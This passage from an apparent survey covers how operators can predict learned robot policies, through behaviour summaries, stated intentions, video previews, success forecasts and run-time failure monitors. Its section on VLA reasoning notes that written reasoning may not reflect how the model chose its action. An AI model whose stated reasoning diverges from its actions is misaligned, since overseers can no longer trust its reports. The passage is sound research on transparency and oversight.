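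However, the language model writes the description before the policy is trained, so it covers the policy's structure and some constants but not the learned weights. Suppose the model writes that steering depends on the car's distance from the centre line. After training, the weight on that distance could be so large that the car swerves back sharply, or so close to zero that it drifts onto the grass. The description would be true in either case. Instructions can mislead in the same way. If a user asks the agent to "go fast" but demonstrates slow driving, the agent learns the slow speed as "fast".

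The summaries also gave people little sense of where their agents would drive well. On tracks they had not trained on, the *InterPReT* agents drove significantly better than those of the comparison group, which gave only demonstrations and received no summary. Yet the two groups' expectations of their agents on new tracks did not differ significantly. *InterPReT* describes the feedback to users as "still very primitive".

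### Errors that matter to an operator

Proofreaders are most likely to miss an error in a summary when it states a rule that a sensible robot would follow. For example, "It picks up the object named in the instruction" describes what a VLA is meant to do, and a log of successful runs will support it. But *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that changing the instruction often failed to change which object the robot policies went for, even though the networks contained information about the new target. A summary would have made the same mistake about Chen and colleagues' VLAs, which carried out familiar movements on the wrong object.

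Rare behaviour tends to disappear as a summary gets shorter. In the Diplomacy work, one stage reduced records of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each to 10,000, and the next combined 36 of those summaries into a single summary of 10,000 tokens, about 1/180 of the length of the original records. An event that occurs in only one game is unlikely to appear in the final summary.

Scoring summaries by their average fidelity can make the problem worse. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) group recorded situations and describe what the situations in each group have in common. A single odd case can remove a useful detail from the description, so they tried leaving out the least frequent situations. Fidelity was highest when they kept only the most common 70% of each group, and they treat the rest as probable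 outliers. That may be reasonable for an antenna controller, one of their test cases, but in the warehouse it could leave out a rare event that operators need to know about, such as a jammed crate that makes the arm swing out.

The method in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) handles rare cases better. A vision-language model explains each recorded failure, and a second model sorts the explanations into named types and reports how common each type is. Failures that fit no type go on a separate list for people to examine. An operator's summary could include a similar list, headed "seen once or twice".

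The results also show how much the summaries depend on the captions. On videos of simulated kitchen robots, the best model's explanation of a failure matched the expert's in 76% of cases, and the worst model's in 10%. On 30 videos of a real robot arm, the best model's rate was 57%, which fell to 42% when it received one frame per second instead of frames chosen for visible changes. The policy was the same throughout, so changing the frame rate could change a summary.

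A caption can also be correct but leave out what the operator needs. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *FineVLA* that most robot recordings come with a short label such as "pick up the cup", which does not mention which arm moves, from which side, or where it touches the object. General-purpose models often miss these details too. A specialised model trained on 47,159 recordings with human-checked descriptions scored 82% on a captioning test, the highest of the models compared. A picker mainly wants to know which side of the robot the arm will come out on, and no language model can recover that from captions that omit it.

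Finally, a summary doesn't show which situations were missing from the log, such as the failed sensor at the drilling cell. *From Actions to Words* proposes letting users ask how an agent would respond to a given condition. If that condition never occurred, a language model could still produce a confident answer from its general knowledge. Hayes and Shah's search would return nothing, which is less misleading. Terra and colleagues keep some of this protection by using the language model only to turn the question into a database query, so there is nothing to summarise if the query finds no records.

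### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

Since neither experts nor users reliably notice false sentences, someone has to test them against the policy. One procedure is:

1. Turn each sentence into a condition and an action that an observer could see. Delete sentences that resist this, such as praise for the agent's "good spatial awareness".
2. Decide what counts as agreement before any runs take place, for example that the arm moves less than five centimetres.
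3. Set up varied situations in which the condition holds, including some that the log lacks.
4. Run the policy in each situation and count the agreements, keeping different kinds of situation separate.
5. Run it in some situations where the condition does not hold.
6. Rewrite or delete the sentence according to the counts.

A language model could do the first step, preferably a different one from the model that wrote the summary, because the original model might interpret a vague sentence in whichever way makes the sentence true. Yan and colleagues used judges from three model families to reduce this kind of circularity.

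Here are invented counts for three sentences about the warehouse robot, with a dummy in place of the picker:

| Condition | Action | Situation tested | Agreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is at the crossing | The robot waits | Person in full view | 40 of 40 |
| | | Person half hidden by the pillar | 31 of 40 |
| Someone is behind the robot | The arm stays still | Crate slides out freely | 40 of 40 |
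| | | Crate jams | 11 of 40 |
| The instruction names a crate | The robot lifts that crate | Crates in their usual places | 40 of 40 |
| | | Two crates swapped | 6 of 40 |

If a crate jams in one lift out of a hundred, the sentence about the arm is right more than 99% of the time (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11/40 ≈ 0.993), but it is wrong in almost three out of four jams. A better version would be "The arm stays still when someone is behind the robot, unless a crate jams. In 40 tests with a jammed crate, it swung out 29 times."

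The fifth step catches a different error, a summary that is accurate but misleading. Suppose the robot also waits in 38 of 40 runs when the crossing is empty. "It waits when someone is at the crossing" is still accurate for people in full view, but it misleads because the robot usually waits there anyway. A picker who sees it waiting might wrongly conclude that it has detected them.

Even if all 40 runs agree, the true failure rate could still be as high as around 7%, with 95% confidence, which is far too high for somebody walking under the arm. In general, the limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 such runs, so it makes sense to use most of the runs to test the sentences that could get someone hurt if they are wrong.

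Terra and colleagues have automated much of this. Their program turns explanations into rules, compares the rules with recorded actions, counts the recorded situations that no rule covers and then lets the rules control the agent. They write the explanations with a template because the three language models they tried for the wording left out some of the information. Template words such as "low" and "high" have fixed numerical thresholds, so the text is simple to convert into rules. Free text is harder to convert because the tester has to decide what words such as "near" mean.

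As with the rules for the Mario game, a fairly accurate description could still perform badly when used to control the agent. For CartPole, one set of rules matched 74% of the recorded actions but achieved only about 15% of the highest reward.

The counts cover only what somebody wrote down. The tester should therefore check the finished summary against the operators' list of questions and add a line for each situation it omits. For the warehouse robot, one line might read "Aisles narrower than those it trained in: not tested."

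## Showing what the robot is about to do

It helps a picker to know that a warehouse robot's arm stays still unless a crate jams, but a picker walking behind the robot cannot see whether the crate in the shelf has jammed. A message at that moment about the robot's next action would help more than any summary of its habits. It could be a statement of intent, a description of expected consequences, a drawing of the planned motion or a predicted video.

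Shifting a lorry into reverse turns on its reversing alarm, so the alarm and the movement have the same cause. If a robot computes its message separately from its action, the message can be wrong even while the robot carries on smoothly. It also matters how far ahead the message stays accurate, and whether that gives the operator enough time to understand it and react, which is three seconds for the picker.

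### Stated intentions

Hayes and Shah's system needed a programmer to write a phrase for every predicate. Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided this by reusing the instructions that an agent receives during training. Their method is called Instruction-based Behavior Explanation. In their test, the agent landed a simulated rocket on the Moon, and the instructions were "fall to the left", "fall straight down" and "fall to the right". To produce a message, the program works in four steps:

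1. Take the policy's preferred action, predict the next state, and repeat this for 60 frames.
2. Calculate how much the rocket's state has changed.
3. Match the change to one of eight groups of similar changes from the highest-scoring training runs.
4. Display the average instruction that accompanied that group, on a scale from left to right.

The method assumes that an agent with a high score was probably following its instructions, so the instructions describe what it did. Averaging also produces intermediate messages, such as "slightly to the right", that nobody gave as an instruction. Because the program simulates the current policy each time, the messages stay up to date as the agent learns.

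Nine students, five of whom saw the messages, watched the first 20 frames of 20 landings and predicted where the rocket would come down 60 frames later. The two groups' accuracy differed significantly on only two landings, and the group that saw the messages did better on one and worse on the other. If the researchers compared all 20 landings at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such difference, so these results are weak evidence for or against the messages.

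In the landing where the messages did harm, the rocket drifted gently to the left. Most of the eight groups described movements to the right, so the messages stayed near the centre and people expected a straight fall. The error came from turning the forecast into a message. The forecast itself was nearly perfect, because the program predicted each state with the game's own physics engine. A real robot has no such engine, so its messages would also contain prediction errors.

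Some newer models produce the statement and the action together. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, trained a vision-language model to output an English sentence along with codes for the next movement of a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table. They conclude that producing the sentence often improves the movement, but the improvement is small. They scored each movement by its cosine similarity to a recorded one, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. After extra training on questions about robot scenes, the model scored 0.16 with a sentence and 0.01 without one. The sentence did not help when the model lacked this training. Even 0.16 is a low score, though each recording shows only one of several sensible ways to push a block.

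A sentence and an action can disagree even when one network produces both. The model can produce the sentence first and use it when producing the action, or choose the action first and then describe it, but neither order forces a match. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the two will agree. They scored each sentence against a human caption, not against the arm's movement, so a sentence about pushing a block to the centre could get full marks while the arm pushed it into a corner.

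Speech is also slow compared with a robot's control loop. Wulff and colleagues suggest making a new statement only after the robot has completed the action described in the previous one. That would suit someone sharing a table with the arm, but a sentence that takes two seconds to hear uses up most of the three seconds the picker has.

### Whether the words match the movement

Some VLAs write out a plan before they act, partly because this can improve their performance. *Do What You Say* (2025) reports that most of the task failures it studied happened because the robot's actions did not follow the written plan. In those cases, an operator who read the plan would have known what the robot should do but would have predicted its actions wrongly.

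Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call written reasoning functional if it improves the robot's decisions, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃) before it outputs a path (a). In a perfectly faithful model, each stage would depend only on the one before it, so the probability of the whole output in state s would be

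p(z₁|s) · p(z₂|z₁) · p(z₃|z₂) · p(a|z₃)

Someone could then change the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", and the car would turn right. In an ordinary reasoning VLA, the path also depends directly on the camera image, so the model can compute the path from the image without using its own text.

An annotator compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA, on 200 samples to see how closely its reasoning text and its path were connected. One version had received extra reinforcement learning to bring its paths closer to those of expert drivers. This training often improved the path even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the reasoning had also improved, so the text and the path were at least partly connected.

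Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links, such as whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks raised its faithfulness by 18% compared with rewarding accurate paths, and by 4% compared with an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action. Passing all five checks does not prove faithfulness, because a model could choose the path separately and write a justification that happens to fit.

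A person standing beside the robot can manage without that proof. If the arm swings out whenever the display reads "arm coming out", and only then, the picker can rely on the display regardless of how the network produced the message. The reasons matter when an operator uses them to predict what the robot will do in a different situation. In the drilling cell, Policy B could display "slowing down because a person has entered", and the message could be accurate every day until the sensor failed.

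Measuring how well the messages match the movements only requires a recording of both. The measurement should focus on moments when the movement changes, because a car that always displayed "keeping lane" would be right most of the time but give the passenger no useful information. It should also include cases where the robot misinterprets its instruction. When Chen and colleagues' VLA put the bowl on the cabinet instead of the plate, a display that repeated the instruction would have been wrong throughout the movement.

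### Expected consequences

A supervisor often cares less about the next movement than about where it leads. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe a method for answering questions such as "Why are you taking this route instead of that one?" It adds a bonus to the policy's Q-values for the actions the person asked about:

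Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_I is the bonus, and Q_f produces an alternative policy that follows the person's suggestion. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the robot's normal behaviour. The program simulates both policies for a set number of steps, translates the simulated states into predicates and outcomes, and reports the differences.

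Suppose the warehouse robot is heading down aisle 7 and the supervisor asks why it isn't using aisle 6. The simulations might produce these invented lists:

| Route | Expected consequences |
| --- | --- |
| Aisle 7 (chosen) | Longer drive; passes the packing bench; delivers on time |
| Aisle 6 (asked about) | Meets a blockage; passes the packing bench; calls the supervisor |

An answer that contrasts the two routes would mention the longer drive, the blockage, the delivery and the call. It would omit the packing bench because both routes pass it, although someone working there might consider the bench the most important item. Contrasting two options is a good way to justify a choice, but it can leave out a hazard they share.

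The method can also miss likely delays. In its simplest form, it follows only the most probable result of each action. If a route has five crossings and the robot has a 30% chance of waiting at each, the simulated robot never waits, but the real one would wait at least once on 83% of trips (1 − 0.7⁵).

Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people, who compared pairs of example explanations and chose the one that helped them more to understand the agent. Participants preferred explanations that gave ample information and that covered the agent's whole strategy rather than one action. The researchers point out that the best next action was usually obvious in their simple grid world, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey measured preference and did not test whether participants could predict the agent's behaviour.

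These simulations use the robot's own policy, but the predicted results come from a separate model of the world, which can be wrong. The program also has to calculate the bonus and run both simulations after it receives the question, so the method would be more suitable for a supervisor who has a minute to assign a task than for a picker in the aisle.

Another approach opens up the Q-value itself. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. The Q-values of the two routes are similar, but the rewards arrive at different times:

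| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Towers and colleagues change the network so that it outputs the whole row, with a final entry for everything beyond the last separate step. Because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, the entries add up to the ordinary Q-value, but that total is not enough to recover the row. They retrained existing agents this way on three Atari games with little loss of performance.

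If the retrained network controls the robot, the robot chooses its action by adding up the same numbers that the operator sees, so the link between message and action is unusually close. The network can also explain the original agent, but it then only approximates what that agent will do. In either case, the numbers are estimates of reward that show when the robot expects to receive it. Like a single Q-value, they don't show the path the arm will take, such as which side of a person's hand it will pass.

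Most operators cannot interpret a row of expected rewards. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) therefore used the language model GPT-4o to turn 40 future steps into a sentence. This introduced errors. In the game Breakout, where each brick is worth 1 point, an expected reward of 0.27 means roughly a 27% chance of breaking a brick. In one such case, GPT-4o wrote that a break was likely, "with a high level of confidence". In Space Invaders, it placed the same two expected hits 2 and 11 steps ahead with one prompt, and 3 and 12 steps ahead with another.

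In the same thesis, 100 people tried to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the game Ms. Pac-Man. They were right 53.0% of the time with clips of what an agent had done after similar past decisions, and 34.9% with the sentences about future rewards. Of the two baseline explanations, a description of the best action scored 28.7% and a map of important parts of the image scored 22.5%. Guessing would give 25%. The clips helped most even though they came from a memory of past behaviour, not from the computation behind the current action. However, identifying a goal differs from predicting a movement. People's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

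### Planned motion in the operator's view

Augmented reality uses a headset or projector to add computer graphics to a person's view of the real scene. To show a planned motion, software uses the joint angles in the policy's predicted actions and the arm's dimensions to calculate where each part of the arm will be, then draws the arm in those positions. The drawing and the motor commands come from the same joint angles, and the motion doesn't have to be described in words. The picker would quickly understand a red area on the floor where the arm is about to swing.

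Fukuchi and colleagues describe a robot, presented by Andersen and colleagues in 2016, that located nearby objects and projected its intentions and instructions onto them. The projections made people and robots more effective and efficient at shared tasks. But people may have benefited mainly from instructions about their own part of the job, which would not make them better at predicting the robot. Programmers also designed everything the robot projected, which is difficult to do for behaviour that a policy has learned.

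A drawing of a learned policy's motion can extend only as far as the current chunk of predicted actions, often about a second. Any part that the next query to the policy may replace should look different, perhaps fainter. The drawing must also line up with the room. If a headset's estimate of its angle is off by three degrees, a drawing two metres away will be about ten centimetres out of place, enough to make a hand appear on the wrong side of a drawn line.

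Even an accurate drawing of the arm may not show whether the task will succeed. In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) replayed expert movements in a simulator with small errors added to the joint angles. The movements succeeded in 80% of trials with errors of 0.05 radians (about three degrees), but in only 30% with errors of 0.1 radians. On a 60-centimetre arm, an extra 0.05 radians at the shoulder moves the hand by three centimetres. An observer could easily overlook that in a drawing, and the drawing would not show the object slipping.

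### Video from a separate world model

A predicted video can show the object as well as the arm. *CTRL-WORLD* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) connects a VLA to a separate world model, which predicts what the robot's cameras will record after given actions. The VLA outputs about one second of actions, and the world model generates the resulting images from three cameras. The VLA then receives the last of these images as if it were real and outputs the next second of actions. The loop can continue for more than 20 seconds.

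The actions in the video therefore come from the actual policy, but only the first second of them is based on a real image. After that, the policy responds to images generated by the world model. If the world model shows a cup in the gripper when the real gripper would have missed it, the VLA will respond to a situation that does not exist. Guo and colleagues report that earlier world models made such mistakes, with objects snapping into the gripper before it touched them. They reduced the problem by including the view from the robot's wrist camera. They also trained on about 19,000 failed attempts alongside 76,000 successes, which they consider crucial for simulating a wide range of futures.

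In a test on 256 recorded ten-second clips, the world model's images were closer to the recordings than those of two earlier models, with about 40% less squared error than the better of the two. The test used the recorded actions, so it did not measure how far the predictions might drift from reality when a VLA and the world model run together.

A preview must also respond to the robot's actions instead of showing what usually happens next. GreenWAM can serve as a world model as well as a policy, and Sidorov and colleagues tested it in that role by scaling the recorded movements of several robots. When they set the movement to zero, less than a fifth of the original motion remained in the generated video. In one example, the bread stayed on the table when the arm was commanded to stay still and ended up on the plate when it was commanded to move. A little movement in a video of a stationary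 robot may not matter to an engineer comparing policies, but it could worry someone standing next to the arm.

Guo and colleagues use their videos to compare and improve policies before running them on a robot. People judge whether each simulated attempt succeeds. An operator could use the videos similarly before assigning an unfamiliar task. If the computer generated the video quickly enough, the operator could watch 20 seconds of it and still have time to send the robot elsewhere.

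### Policies that predict their own video

A world-action model is a policy that predicts both its next actions and video of what will happen. In GreenWAM, one part of the network produces the video and another produces the actions, and the two parts exchange information at every layer. The video is therefore part of the computation that produces the movement, but the movement may still differ from the video.

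Sidorov and colleagues (October 2026) compared GreenWAM's predicted images with what the camera showed after the robot moved. They used 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The policy had trained on 50 demonstrations of each task in plain scenes. The tests included similar plain scenes and randomised ones with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

In successful runs in the familiar scenes, the predictions had about a ninth of the squared error that repeating the last image would give. This is a median, calculated from the 9.6-decibel improvement the researchers report. The comparison matters because most of the picture barely changes in a second, so even a useless preview could look accurate.

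The accuracy of the video was also related to success, much more strongly in the randomised scenes:

| Scenes | Accuracy of predicted video | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | All but the least accurate 6% of runs | 86–96%, depending on accuracy |
| Randomised | Most accurate group | 85% |
| Randomised | Least accurate group, a third of runs | 27% |

Accurate predictions were linked to success even when the researchers looked only at the first 100 steps. Randomised runs with accurate early predictions succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so a failure alarm could compare predicted images with actual ones. Some of the overall link might arise because failing runs produce strange images that are hard to predict.

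The researchers then examined 20 failures from each kind of scene. In 19 of the 20 failures in familiar scenes, the predicted video was correct and showed the bad outcome, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order or an object falling beside its target. The policy had chosen the wrong actions but correctly predicted their result, so an operator who knew the task could have recognised the mistake in the preview.

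In the randomised scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from how the policy interpreted the changed scene. In some, the predicted video did not match what happened and would have misled an operator. In others, the video correctly showed the robot grasping the wrong object, which an operator could have caught. The published count does not separate the two. Twenty failures is a small sample, but in this one the preview was least reliable in unfamiliar surroundings, where operators would need it most. Sidorov and colleagues note that the developers of another world-action model, DreamZero, blamed most of its failures on the predicted video. The GreenWAM results suggest that whether the video is to blame depends on whether the scene is familiar.

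The operator would also have little time to react. GreenWAM predicts about 1.07 seconds ahead, and in these tests the robot carried out each prediction in full before making the next. A person would have about a second to notice the wrong block, decide to intervene and press a button, while the arm was already moving. The robot could pause to show each preview, but a two-second pause before every one-second movement would triple the length of the job. Pausing only before movements that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper over the packing station, seems more practical.

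A world-action model can make longer previews by continuing from the images it has generated, but errors then build up. For now, its previews are probably more useful to a supervisor who can stop the robot between movements than to someone within reach of the robot's arm.

### Systems that skip the video

Generating video takes much more computation than generating actions, and some 2026 systems no longer do it while the robot is running. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses future video in training but normally generates only actions afterwards, which takes about 85 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The operator therefore gets no preview by default. The network can still generate a video of the expected result from the chosen actions, but the video plays no part in choosing them.

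Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, measured what skipping the video costs in performance. They compared matched policies that differed in whether the actions could draw on the predicted video:

| Test | Success with video | Success without video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed scenes | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
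| New tasks, seen only in videos | 69.9% | 5.9% |

A buyer who tested the two policies only on familiar tasks would see almost no difference. On this evidence, developers would have a good reason to keep the video, which would also give operators a preview.

Video models of this kind start from random noise and gradually turn it into images, but the same study found that running the video part of the network once, while the future frames were still pure noise, recovered almost all of the lost performance. A policy built on this idea, Simple-WAM, reached 79.5% in changed scenes and ran 3.8 times as fast as the version that generated the full video. It produces no preview for an operator, because the future frames never become images. Since developers can get most of the benefit of prediction without producing a preview, a warehouse that wants one may have to ask for it in the contract.

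A policy can produce a video preview and still respond quickly. Sidorov and colleagues trained a faster version of GreenWAM that generates video and actions in a single step. It responds in 35 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the optimised original on the same type of graphics card. On a physical humanoid packing a bag, it completed 41 of 45 instructions in familiar conditions, two fewer than the original. But the comparison of predicted and actual images used a slower version that refined each prediction over eight steps, so it does not show whether the fast version's images are good enough for an operator to rely on.

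## Forecasting whether the robot will succeed or fail

A supervisor with a minute to decide whether to send the warehouse robot for a crate wrapped in shiny film needs to know how likely the robot is to drop the crate, but does not need a preview of the arm's movements. With the hypothetical costs used earlier, the robot is worth sending only if the chance of a drop is below 10%. Once the robot is on its way, the supervisor needs a different forecast that warns of trouble while there is still time to step in.

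### How people use a success rate

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how non-experts use forecasts made before a task. They gathered results and videos from published tests of three robot models, including OpenVLA, on 16 household tasks. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed attention checks.

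Before each task, participants saw a picture of the robot and up to four pieces of information. For the task of moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, these were:

| Kind of information | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Estimated success rate | 1 in 5 |
| Estimated failure | Trying to pick up an object other than the tea |
| Success rate on a related task (putting away a can of soup) | 4 in 5 |
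| Failure on that related task | Grasping the can, then stopping |

Each of the four kinds can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. Each participant saw every combination once, randomly paired with a task. They rated their confidence, comfort and trust, then watched a video of a real attempt. The video showed a success or a failure, chosen at random in proportion to the robot's real success rate.

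The researchers inferred people's predictions from their responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task", rather than asking for predictions directly. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. By this measure, only the estimated success rate significantly improved accuracy, and people given it were right 61.9% of the time.

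That score is poor, because the robots' success rates averaged about 66%, so someone who always predicted success would have been right about that often. Predicting success whenever the estimate was above 50% would have raised this to about 76%. Part of the gap is due to the scoring, since a person who reads "60%" could sensibly answer "neutral". One participant wrote that an estimate below 70% "felt iffy". The study is therefore better evidence about which information helps than about how well people can forecast.

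Participants may also have been too confident. When they chose the highest confidence rating, the average estimate of the robot's success rate was only about 76%.

The success rate on a related task did not significantly improve predictions, although 84% of participants called it useful, more than for any other kind of information. The published task list suggests that tasks that look almost the same to a person, such as putting away soup and putting away tea, may differ in difficulty for the robot. Three members of the laboratory had chosen the most similar task for each of the 16, but the two success rates in a pair differed by 30 percentage points on average. The robots succeeded at two of the tasks only 20% of the time, and in both cases the related task had a success rate of 80%.

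Most participants also valued the failure descriptions (63% for estimated failures and 71% for failures on related tasks). The descriptions made people feel better informed but no more comfortable about having the robot do the task at home. This is hardly a fault, since reading that the robot may drop a pan lid should not reassure anyone. The warning might prompt people to move a glass out of the way, but the study did not measure such preparation.

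In a second study, 14 people in a university lobby watched a robot arm repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf. Its policy, trained for this one task, usually succeeded but failed regularly. Most participants again rated all four kinds of information as useful, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the four. Some of their worries were more concrete than those of the online group, such as a can damaging a ceramic floor. Participants did not predict the outcome of any attempt, so the study cannot show whether standing beside the robot improves forecasts.

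The online study's main limitation is that its "estimates" were real test results presented as the robot's own estimates. Participants therefore had a forecast as good as the data allowed, and a robot estimating its chances on an untested task will probably do worse. Even the real results were rough, because most came from only five attempts. For four successes in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 28% to 99%. This imprecision didn't affect the study, because the program chose videos in the same proportions as the test results, but it would matter a lot to someone deciding about the next attempt.

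### Where an estimate can come from

The simplest basis for a forecast is the robot's own record. By the 3/n rule, 30 deliveries of film-wrapped crates without a drop would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a drop is below about 10%. If the robot has carried only cardboard crates, the display should give the count for those and name the task, so that the supervisor can judge how similar it is to the new one. Nineteen of Sheidlower and colleagues' participants said that the value of past results depended on this similarity.

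Simulated rollouts can cover a task the robot has not tried. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested them with 155 people, who had to get a simulated robot across a grid containing obstacles, debris and craters. Participants could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task. They could see only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored.

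Before some of the tasks, a program ran the robot's policy 100 times in simulation. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 for every step. The program compared the runs that scored above zero with those that scored below, and turned the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The participant then read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

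Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than with none. People also aborted more tasks, which may account for some of the avoided failures. Participants lost 3 bonus points for aborting and 5 for a failure, so aborting was the better choice for someone who couldn't steer around the danger by hand if the chance of failure was above 60%. The reports had a clearer effect on people's behaviour than on their ratings of the robot's reliability and capability, which did not rise significantly.

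The simulations contained the same debris and craters as the real task, an advantage a warehouse simulator would not have. They also ran the policy as designed, but some participants had a robot that moved at random half the time. If that robot's reports came from the same simulations, they would have been too optimistic. Worn motors or a dirty camera could cause the same error in a real robot's reports.

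The reports belong to a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which also considers other influences on performance, such as the quality of the robot's model of the world. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a study in which 255 online supervisors saw maps of delivery problems, with or without statements of the robot's self-confidence, and authorised or cancelled each delivery, which is almost exactly the warehouse supervisor's decision. According to Conlon and colleagues, Brett Israelsen's 2019 results from a supervisory task showed improvements in both trust and performance and are promising but preliminary.

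A forecast made before the task can go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the program compare the robot's observations with its model's predictions during the task. When a quick statistical test finds that the two have diverged, the program reassesses the robot's chances. The test can only detect divergence in things that the model predicts. If the drilling cell's model did not predict that the warning lamp lights up when a person enters, a lamp that stayed dark would not trigger a new assessment. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) use self-assessment to help decide how much autonomy to give the robot.

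A percentage alone doesn't tell the operator what to do about a bad forecast. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich add that information in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. Engineers list the assumptions the robot's software relies on, such as that the gripper can grasp the blocks in front of it, and write a check for each. A model trained on past runs then estimates the chance of success from the results of the checks. To find out how much an assumption matters, the program reverses the result of its check and recalculates the chance.

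In one run, a simulated robot arranging nine blocks on a table had an estimated success chance of about 5%. According to the accompanying text, the chance would have been 75% if the robot had been able to grasp the blocks, so an operator reading it would know what to fix. When the blocks became graspable a few seconds later, the estimate rose to about 75%.

Given one successful run and one failed run, the model would give the successful run the higher chance of success about 92% of the time. Its percentages were off by 8.6 points on average, which is too much for a supervisor whose limit is 10%. The test used only 19 runs, and no operators took part. Someone also has to think of each assumption in advance, just as someone has to write each predicate for Hayes and Shah's rules.

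### Alarms while the robot is working

A run-time monitor is a program that tracks a robot as it works and raises an alarm if the run seems to be failing. An operator can use critical states to learn in advance which moments to watch, whereas a monitor responds to the run in progress. Developers have based monitors on signals such as inconsistent plans, unfamiliar observations and the predicted results of planned actions.

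Successive chunks of predicted actions often overlap, because the policy plans again before the robot has finished the last chunk. If one plan takes the gripper to the left of a cup and the next takes it to the right, the arm may hit the cup. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, measures this inconsistency. A policy may have two good ways around the cup, so comparing single plans could cause false alarms. The program therefore samples many plans at each step and compares the whole collections:

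η = D(P₁, P₂) + D(P₂, P₃) + …

P₁ and P₂ are the collections from the first and second steps, restricted to the moments that both cover, and D is a statistical measure of how much they differ. The alarm sounds when η passes a threshold that 95% of earlier successful runs stayed below. This limits false alarms to about 5% only if new runs resemble the earlier ones, and runs at a new site may not.

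A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent. Chen and colleagues' VLA, which moved smoothly towards the wrong object, is probably an example. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures. Agia added a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. The combination caught 93%, but the share of successful runs with a false alarm rose by 7 percentage points. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to hit something.

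Some monitors detect unfamiliar observations by comparing the robot's camera images with images from earlier successful runs. These monitors can raise false alarms after harmless changes, such as repainted warehouse shelves, because robots often succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In Agia's simulated box-closing task, the robots succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but three detectors based on image similarity raised a false alarm in every one of those successful runs.

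FLOAT, the failure detector in *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reduces this problem by comparing the whole run so far with every human demonstration and measuring the distance to the closest one. A single odd image then affects the result less than a lasting departure from the demonstrations. FLOAT can still raise a false alarm when a robot is slow. For example, it raised an alarm when a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug but then hung it up successfully.

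Both approaches depend on evidence that something is already going wrong, and Agia states that his method detects failures as they occur and does not predict them. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to raise the alarm earlier. One part of the monitor learns from recordings of successful and failed runs to estimate risk from the current camera image. A second part uses the robot's planned actions to predict how the first part would represent the resulting scene, then estimates the risk of that predicted scene. The operator gets an alarm if either estimate is too high, but no predicted video.

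The second part does use the planned actions. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so a useless monitor scores 50%.

These are some of the published detection rates:

| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | Good runs with a false alarm |
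| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agia, both checks | Real robot pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
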